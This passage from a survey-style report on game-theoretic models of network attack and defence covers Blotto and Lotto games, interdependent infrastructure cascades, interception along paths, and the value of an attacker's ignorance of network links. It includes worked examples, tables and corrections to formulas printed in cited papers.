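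If X = 1, Y = 8 and r = 2, the stronger side usually wins. The hub of a star then survives only one time in 65, and the defender keeps about 1.5 per cent of the value. If the defender splits the network into 16 separate groups of equal size and leaves them all undefended, the attacker captures eight groups and the defender keeps the other eight, which hold 3.1 per cent of the value. The theorem applies only to connected networks, so it doesn't rule this out.

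An operator without defences should therefore design the network according to whether an attack can spread. Dziubiński and Goyal's defender adds links so that the network survives the loss of a few nodes. If an attack could travel along those links, the loss of one node would lead to the loss of the whole network, so the operator should remove links instead.

Seeing the defence, however, gives the attacker almost no advantage on a large star. The attacker would capture outer nodes and then attack the hub even if it couldn't see where the units were. The defender wouldn't gain by secretly moving a unit from the hub to an outer node either, because the attacker probably wouldn't attack that node and would face a weaker hub.

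### Attacks that must pass other targets

An attacker may also have to pass through nodes without using them as bases, as when a smuggler carries a package through several airports. In *Attack and interception in networks*, Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta (2023) study an attacker who chooses a target and a path to it, and each node along the path may intercept the attack. Unlike in the previous models, all players move at the same time, and each node has its own defender who cares only about attacks aimed at that node.

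Defender i chooses the probability x_i of intercepting an attack, which lowers its payoff by x_i²/2. If an attack on node i succeeds, the attacker gains b_i and the defender loses b_i. Bloch and colleagues prove that the game has a unique equilibrium when no two targets have the same value. The attacker usually randomises, unless one target is so valuable that it is worth attacking despite its defence.

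They also find that the attacker can be worse off when a target becomes more valuable or when the network gains a link. An example with two targets in a line shows both effects. The attacker must pass target 1 to reach target 2. Each defender chooses an interception probability equal to its target's value times the probability that an attack aimed at it arrives. The attacker must also expect the same payoff from either target, which requires 1 − x₂ = b₁/b₂. With b₁ = 0.3, the equilibria are as follows.

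| Network | x₁ | x₂ | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, b₂ = 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.571 | 0.287 |
| Line, b₂ = 0.9 | 0.063 | 0.667 | 0.281 |
| Line plus a direct link to target 2, b₂ = 0.9 | 0.070 | 0.690 | 0.279 |

When target 2 becomes more valuable, its defender protects it so much better that the attacker chooses target 1 more often. The defender of target 1 then intercepts more attacks, including those on their way to target 2, so the attacker does worse against both.

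The direct link lets the attacker avoid target 1, so the defender of target 2 can no longer rely on interceptions there and invests more in its own defence. The attacker would be better off without the link, because the defenders prepare for its use. Bloch and colleagues compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

The effects are small in this example, and the effect of links depends on the defenders acting separately. Bloch and colleagues show that when a single agency protects every target on a line, an extra link out of the attacker's starting point never hurts the attacker. The attacker does worse against the agency than against separate defenders, but the first target may also do worse under the agency, so it might need a subsidy to take part.

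### Power, control and water networks

Engineering studies of linked infrastructure often let the defender move first. *An attack-defense game on interdependent networks* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) models a power network and a control network with six nodes each. Each power node and its paired control node depend on each other, so they fail together. A node also fails if it loses all its connections within its own network.

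One failure can therefore cause many others. If power node 5 fails, so does control node 5. Power nodes 4 and 6 are then isolated and fail, taking their control nodes with them. This isolates control node 3, which fails along with its power node, leaving two of the six pairs working.

The defender gets 10 points for each surviving pair and loses 5 for each failed one, while the attacker gets 10 for each failed pair and loses 5 for each surviving one. If the cascade leaves fewer than two pairs, the whole system fails. An intact system gives the defender 60 points and the attacker −30, and total failure reverses these scores.

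In the benchmark case, each player has 12 units and the defender visibly places one on each node. Under the lottery form of the Tullock rule, an attacker who also spreads its force evenly leaves the system intact only once in 4,096 attacks on average. But the attacker doesn't need to attack every node, because the failure of pair 1 brings down pair 2 and the failure of pair 5 brings down the other three. By our calculation, an attacker who puts six units on power node 1 and six on power node 5 destroys the whole system 73 per cent of the time.

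The paper's printed probabilities overstate the chance of total failure. If an attack hits pairs 1 and 2 directly and misses the others, four pairs should survive, just as when it hits only pair 1, but the formulas count this case as the loss of the whole system.

Peng and colleagues also replace expected points with cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people judge risks in which losses weigh more than gains and probabilities are distorted. With their parameters, a loss of 30 points weighs more than twice as much as a gain of 60. The two players' original points always add up to 30, so a defender who cared only about expected points could never do worse by hiding a random allocation than by showing a fixed one. When each player weighs losses more heavily, the game is no longer constant-sum and this guarantee no longer holds.

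In *Game Theory-Based Defense Strategies Against Coordinated Attacks on Multi-State Interdependent Critical Infrastructures*, Clavijo Mesa, Wu and Zio (2025) apply prospect theory to a power grid linked to a water network. The components can work at reduced capacity, so an attack may degrade a service without stopping it. They choose the critical nodes by their position in the combined network and estimate how much of each service an attack would disrupt.

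## What the attacker knows about the links

An operator usually knows its own network better than an attacker does. The attacker may see which substations serve busy districts without knowing which ones keep the others running. Ferdowsi and colleagues find that links leave the defender's normalised payoff unchanged when both sides know them, but argue that the defender gains when only the defender knows them.

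In their model, the defender values node i at g_i, which includes the harm its failure causes to other nodes, and the attacker values it at h_i, which does not. They prove that if the failure of the most valuable node brings down the least valuable one and there are no other links, the attacker's ignorance of the links raises the defender's expected payoff and leaves the attacker's unchanged.

They also calculate payoffs for their nine-node network, with a defender who has 2.5 times the attacker's budget. If the attacker knows the links, the attacker gets 0.2 and the defender gets 0.8. In three other cases, the attacker doesn't know the links, which in each case raise the weight of one node and lower the weights of the other eight.

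| Case | Node that gains weight | h_i | g_i | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reference node | 0.267 | 0.328 | 0.8034 | 0.2 |
| 2 | One of three main nodes | 0.133 | 0.218 | 0.8081 | 0.2 |
| 3 | One of five ordinary nodes | 0.067 | 0.164 | 0.8130 | 0.2 |

### A game in which the players value targets differently

These payoffs come from the General Lotto game with unequal values, which Kovenock and Roberson solved in 2015. For a strong enough defender, the solution has a short form. Let M be the sum of h_i²/g_i over all nodes. In equilibrium,

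- the defender draws its force at node i uniformly between 0 and 2Xh_i;
- the attacker strikes node i with probability Yh_i/(XMg_i), using a force drawn from the same range.

Neither player can gain by changing strategy. An extra unit of attacking force at node i raises the chance of capture by 1/(2Xh_i). The attacker values the node at h_i, so the expected gain is 1/(2X) at every node. An extra unit of defence at node i saves the defender g_i/(2Xh_i) times the probability of a strike, a product equal to Y/(2X²M) at every node. Both players are therefore indifferent about where to send their force, and both strategies use exactly the available budget on average.

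Half of the strikes succeed, so node i falls with probability Yh_i/(2XMg_i). Multiplying by g_i and adding over the nodes gives the defender's expected loss. The defender's payoff is therefore

- 1 − Y/(2XM), provided that h_i/g_i ≤ XM/Y for every node.

The condition keeps the probability of each strike at or below 1. M − 1 equals the sum of (h_i − g_i)²/g_i, so M is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the two sets of values are the same.

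In the three cases, M is 1.017, 1.042 and 1.069. With Y/(2X) = 0.2, the formula gives 0.8034, 0.8081 and 0.8130, which match the table. Games with unequal values can have several equilibria, but by our calculation each of these cases has only one.

However, Ferdowsi and colleagues print a different general formula for their theorem. In this report's notation, it gives the defender 1 + (X − 2Y)/(2XM), which is more than the whole system's value of 1 whenever the defender has over twice the attacker's budget. If the reference node in the nine-node network brought down one ordinary node, M would be about 1.01, and the printed formula would give 1.099 instead of the correct payoff of 0.802.

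One of the theorem's conditions is also reversed. The proof requires the defender to be strong enough, which in this network means a budget about 6 per cent larger than the attacker's. Neither error affects the table or the conclusion that the defender's payoff rises in this equilibrium.

### Mismatch, not symmetry

Ferdowsi and colleagues attribute the larger gains to symmetry. In their simulations, the defender's payoff rose as links made the nodes' true values more equal. But the formula depends on how far g is from h, and g can move away from h in either direction.

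Suppose two nodes look equally valuable, so h = (0.5, 0.5), but links make the first far more important, so g = (0.9, 0.1). M is then 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1, or 2.78. With the same budget ratio of 2.5, the defender's payoff is 0.928. The defender gains much more than in any of the three cases, although the links have made the nodes less equal. If the nodes look equally valuable and really are, M is 1 and the defender gains nothing.

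The simulations showed a gain from symmetry because h started unequal and stayed fixed, so as the true values approached 1/9 each, they moved away from what the attacker believed. When all nine equal 1/9, M is 1.32 and the defender's payoff is 0.848, about 6 per cent more than 0.8. That matches the largest increase that Ferdowsi and colleagues report.

The attacker's payoff stays at 0.2 only because the model measures it in perceived values. In the third case, the two payoffs add up to 1.013, more than the system is worth. Measured in true values, the attacker's gain falls from 0.2 to 0.187. In the two-node example, it falls to 0.072, though the attacker still believes it gains 0.2.

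### A strategy that needs the missing information

A deeper problem with using this equilibrium to describe ignorance is that the attacker's strategy contains g_i, which the attacker is supposed not to know.

In the two-node example, the attacker strikes the first node 8 per cent of the time and the second 72 per cent of the time, although it believes they are equally valuable. The defender's strategy makes the attacker indifferent between the nodes, so the attacker has no reason to prefer these probabilities to any others. These probabilities make the defender indifferent, and calculating them requires knowing how much the defender values each node. An attacker who knew this could infer that the first node was important.

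The equilibrium better describes an attacker who knows what the defender values but has different aims, such as a group that wants publicity and doesn't care how much a blackout costs.

### An attacker who doesn't suspect the links

We can model ignorance more directly by assuming that the attacker plays the ordinary Lotto game with the values h and that the defender knows this. The attacker then strikes each node i with probability Y/X and draws its force there uniformly between 0 and 2Xh_i.

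A force of 2Xh_i makes node i completely safe. Up to that amount, each unit of defence saves value in proportion to g_i/h_i. The defender should therefore start with the node where this ratio is highest, make it safe, and move on to the next. Making every node safe would take 2X units, twice the available budget, so the defender can protect nodes that hold half of the perceived value. If K is the largest true value it can protect in this way, counting a partly protected node in proportion, its payoff is

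- 1 − (Y/X)(1 − K).

In the third case, the defender makes the linked ordinary node safe and spends the rest of its budget on the other nodes. K is 0.552, which gives a payoff of 0.821. In the two-node example, the defender spends its whole budget on the first node. K is then 0.9 and the payoff is 0.96.

| Case | Different values, as in the 2017 paper | Attacker who doesn't suspect the links |
|---|---|---|
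| 1 | 0.8034 | 0.817 |
| 2 | 0.8081 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 0.8130 | 0.821 |
| Two nodes, g = (0.9, 0.1) | 0.928 | 0.96 |

The second model gives a higher payoff in these examples, but it can give a lower one when the attacker greatly overvalues an unimportant node, because an attacker with different aims would spend most of its force on that node.

An attacker that looks only at its total results has no reason to suspect a mistake. Its strategy makes every unit of defence save the same perceived value, so it still captures an average perceived value of 0.2. It might suspect a mistake if it noticed that one unremarkable node never fell.

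A defender who relies on the attacker's ignorance also takes a risk. The next table returns to the two nodes, with budgets of 10 and 4, and compares three ways of defending them. In the last column, the attacker knows the links and the defender's strategy, but not the amounts the defender has drawn.

| Defender's strategy | Payoff against an attacker who doesn't suspect the links | Payoff against an attacker who knows the links |
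|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy for h | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Equilibrium strategy for g | 0.864 | 0.80 |
| All 10 units on the first node | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The equilibrium strategy for g is the cautious choice because it guarantees 0.8. It does better if the attacker misjudges the nodes, because an ignorant attacker sometimes sends the second node more force than the defender would ever place there. But the extra payoff can be tiny. In the third case of the nine-node network, the cautious strategy yields 0.802 against an ignorant attacker, compared with 0.821 for the best reply, so most of the gain there comes from knowing what the attacker believes.

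### Limits on what ignorance is worth

If the game is constant-sum in true values, the attacker's ignorance never hurts an informed defender. In such games, as Paarporn and Marden describe, the defender's equilibrium strategy earns at least its equilibrium payoff against every attack, including an ignorant attacker's. A defender who knows what the attacker believes can keep this strategy or switch to a better one.

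The argument holds for any form of link, including cascades, weakest links and cut sets, under the auction rule or the Tullock rule, and with hard or average budgets.

At least in the Lotto game, the attacker's ignorance of the links can cancel the extra damage they cause, but it can't make a linked system safer than the same system without links. This assumes that links only add to the damage, so that L(S) is never less than the sum of the h_i in S. If X ≥ Y, an attacker who plays the equilibrium for h captures nodes whose own values add up to at least Y/(2X) on average, whatever the defender does, so the defender's actual average loss is at least that large.

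Normalised payoffs measure the defender's loss as a share of a total that the links enlarge. In the third case, the stand-alone losses add up to about 1.12, so an informed attacker causes an expected loss of 0.223 before normalisation. The loss is 0.209 in the equilibrium that Ferdowsi and colleagues use. If the attacker doesn't suspect the links and the defender responds optimally, it is 0.200, the same as without links. Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that the defender does better with links and an ignorant attacker than with independent nodes, but this is true only of the loss as a share of the larger total.

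### Links that the weights don't show

The mismatch formula also does not account for a kind of ignorance that can matter more. In the earlier system of four equal nodes where any failure brings down all four, g_i = h_i = 1/4 and M = 1, so the formula implies that an attacker loses nothing by ignoring the links.

But an attacker who believes that the nodes are independent has no reason to keep its strikes apart. With X = 10 and Y = 1, it strikes each node a tenth of the time, just as an informed attacker would, and it doesn't care which strikes coincide. The outcome depends on how it happens to combine them. Suppose the defender plays its weakest-link strategy and puts the same random amount on every node:

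- if the attacker strikes one node at a time, the expected loss is 0.2, as against an informed attacker;
- if it decides separately for each node, the expected loss is 0.181;
- if it strikes all four together with equal forces, the expected loss is 0.05.

In the last case, the attacker wins or loses all four contests together, so three of its four successful strikes add nothing. The loss falls to what it would be without links. The defender benefits without knowing anything about the attacker's beliefs, since it is playing its ordinary equilibrium strategy.

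An attacker that misjudges the links can send its force to the wrong nodes, or send the right force to each node but in the wrong combination. Reweighting the nodes captures only the first mistake.

### When the defence gives the links away

A defender who acts on its knowledge of the links may reveal it to an attacker who can inspect the defences before striking. For example, heavy protection around an unremarkable substation suggests that the substation is important.

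Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, analyses a dilemma of this kind. The defender knows how vulnerable its sites are and moves first. In the version that *Choosing what to protect* describes, there are two assets, and only the defender knows how vulnerable one of them is. Extra protection reduces the damage from an attack but may also attract one.

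Powell finds that secrecy generally matters more than the need to protect more vulnerable sites if those sites are at least as hard to protect at the margin as less vulnerable ones. The defender then pools, meaning it allocates its resources in the same way however vulnerable the site is. If more vulnerable sites are easier to protect at the margin, the need to protect them may outweigh secrecy.

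The secret in Powell's model is about vulnerability, but a secret about links creates a similar tension. Suppose an attacker can strike one of two nodes. One is a hub, and the defender loses 9 if it falls and 1 if the other node falls. The attacker knows these figures but not which node is the hub. An undefended node always falls if struck, and each 0.1 units of defence lowers the chance that it falls by 10 percentage points. The attacker sees the allocation and knows the defender's rule for choosing it.

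| Total defence | Expected loss if the defender splits it equally | Expected loss if the defender puts it all on the hub |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

With 0.2 units, the defender can do little to protect the hub and does better to hide which node it is. With 0.8 units, the hub is safe enough to reveal. The two rules are equally good at about 0.62 units.

In a constant-sum game, the attacker's ignorance of the links doesn't hurt the defender even when the defence is visible, because the defender can still choose the allocation it would show to an informed attacker. But the defender may no longer benefit from that ignorance. With 0.2 units on the hub, the expected loss is 7.2, the same as if the attacker had known the links from the start.

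Kovenock and Roberson argue that simultaneous moves are a better model when a defender can conceal its resources or randomly move them quickly enough that the attacker can't react. This might apply to random monitoring of a computer network, but not to a wall around a transformer.

### Defenders who don't know the links either

The guarantee depends on the defender knowing g. If both players rely on h, each node in an additive Lotto game falls with probability Y/(2X). The normalised payoff at the 2017 budget ratio is again 0.8, the same as when both players know g, because both make the same mistake.

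The defender is at risk when the attacker knows the network better than it does. If the defender draws its forces according to h, the attacker does best to start with the nodes where g_i/h_i is highest. In the third case, this reduces the defender's payoff from 0.8 to about 0.716. An informed defender gains at most 0.021 from the attacker's ignorance, about a quarter of what a defender can lose through its own.

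The attacker may also have private information about how it values the targets. *Choosing what to protect* describes work by Nikoofal and Zhuang in which the defender knows only a range for each of these values and leaves no target undefended.

### Attackers who want something else

An attacker's ignorance of the links can hurt an informed defender if the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from a city and can attack one of two systems. Attacking the billing system would earn the group 2 and cost the city 1. Attacking the power system looks as if it would earn the group 3, but it would also shut down the banks, so the group would collect nothing and the city would lose 10. A group that knew about this link would attack the billing system, but an ignorant group attacks the power system and leaves both sides worse off.

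The defender still has a guarantee in such a game, but it may be much lower than the defender's payoff against an informed attacker. The city is better off if the group understands the links, so it has a reason to publish them.

Payoffs are also harder to predict when the players value the battlefields differently. In an example by Kovenock and Roberson, two players with equal budgets agree about battlefields that hold a tenth of the value. The rest is split into two halves, and each player values the battlefields in one half nine times as much as its opponent does. The game has five equilibria, and a player's payoff ranges from 0.54 to 0.93 of the total value it places on the battlefields, depending on which one is played. In each of the two most unequal equilibria, one player gets the lowest payoff and the other gets the highest, although their positions are symmetric. A comparison between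 informed and ignorant attackers could therefore depend on which equilibrium the analyst chose for each.

### Attackers who know that they don't know

An attacker may know that links exist but not where they are, and it can then hedge. This is a game of incomplete information, in which each player chooses the best strategy given its beliefs about what it doesn't know.

We can solve the two-node example in this form. The attacker knows that one node is worth 0.9 and the other 0.1, but not which is which, and each is equally likely to be the important one. The defender's budget is again 10 and the attacker's is 4. In equilibrium, the defender draws its force uniformly between 0 and 1.67 for the unimportant node and between 1.67 and 16.67 for the important one. At each node, the attacker sends no force 60 per cent of the time, draws its force from the lower range 20 per cent of the time and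 from the upper range the other 20 per cent.

Each unit of attacking force then yields 0.03 on average, so the attacker gets 0.12 and the defender 0.88. The defender gains 0.08 from the attacker's uncertainty, half of what it could gain if the attacker didn't suspect the links.

By these figures, an attacker with only 2.4 units would earn the same 0.12 if both sides knew the links. The attacker should therefore be willing to give up to 1.6 of its 4 units to learn which node is important, even if the defender finds out that it knows.

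In *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2019) study the same kind of uncertainty when the informed player has the smaller budget. In their Lotto game, one of three battlefields is worth 1 and the others are worth α and β, both less than 1. The values can be arranged in three equally likely ways, and only the informed player knows which arrangement applies.

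Information about the links provably always helps the informed player. If α and β are close to zero, it is worth as much as tripling the budget, because the uninformed player must spread its force over three battlefields while the informed one can concentrate on one. With half of its opponent's budget, the informed player can expect almost two-thirds of the value, compared with a quarter if neither side knows the arrangement. This share falls to about 49 per cent if α and β are both 0.2.

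The informed player does less well in their game with hard budgets and two battlefields. Information still improves its payoff, but an informed player with the smaller budget can never expect more than half of the value. Paarporn and colleagues also show that with any number of battlefields, a player with a large enough budget can secure at least half of the expected value without information. If the number of battlefields, n, is even, a budget of more than n/2 times the opponent's is enough, because the player can put more than the opponent's entire budget on each battlefield in the more valuable half.

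Most other work on incomplete information concerns the players' budgets or private tastes. *A Blotto game with Incomplete Information* (Adamo and Matros, 2009) assumes that each player knows the values of the battlefields and its own budget, but not the other players' budgets. If the distribution of budgets satisfies a concavity condition, each player divides its budget in proportion to the values. Uncertainty about budgets removes the need to randomise, and the player with the largest budget wins every battlefield.

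This regularity would increase what an attacker loses by not knowing the links. Suppose the attacker's budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the defender has 0.5. If both know the values of the two nodes, the defender expects to win half of the total. Now suppose the true values are 0.9 and 0.1, but the attacker doesn't know this and divides its budget equally. It never sends more than 0.5 to either node, so a defender who puts everything on the important node always holds it and gets 0.9.

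In *A Blotto Game with Multi-Dimensional Incomplete Information* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010), each player knows its own battlefield values but only the distribution of its opponent's. In equilibrium, a player's force at each battlefield is proportional to the square of its value there. We can check this for three battlefields and budgets of 1 when each player's values are drawn uniformly from the part of the unit sphere with no negative coordinates, so that their squares add up to 1. The opponent's value at any battlefield is then uniform between 0 and 1. If the opponent sends the square of its value to each battlefield, a force of x wins with probability √x, and a player maximises its expected winnings by doing the same. *A Class of N-Player Colonel Blotto Games With Multidimensional Private Information* (Ewerhart and Kovenock, 2021) extends the analysis to more players.

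An attacker that doesn't know about the links is wrong about the consequences of its own success. Private values here involve no such mistake by either side, because they are what each player cares about.

In *Incomplete and Asymmetric Information in General Lotto Games*, by Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, one player's budget is public while the other's is private and takes one of two values. *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (2022) adds an earlier stage in which a player can send signals about its budget. *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, by Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024), gives one side a chance of seeing the other's force before choosing its own, and compares the value of this information with the value of greater strength.

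*Smooth Information Gathering in Two-Player Noncooperative Games* (Palafox, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest of these to modelling an attacker who maps a network. In its model, players first decide how much to invest in gathering information and then play the main game. One application is a tower-defence game, similar to Blotto, in which the values of the battlefields are uncertain.

In their survey, Paarporn and Marden classify the papers they list on incomplete information as assuming that payoffs add up across battlefields. These models can describe an attacker who is unsure how much each node is worth, but not the attacker in the four-node example, who values every node correctly without knowing that one breach is enough.
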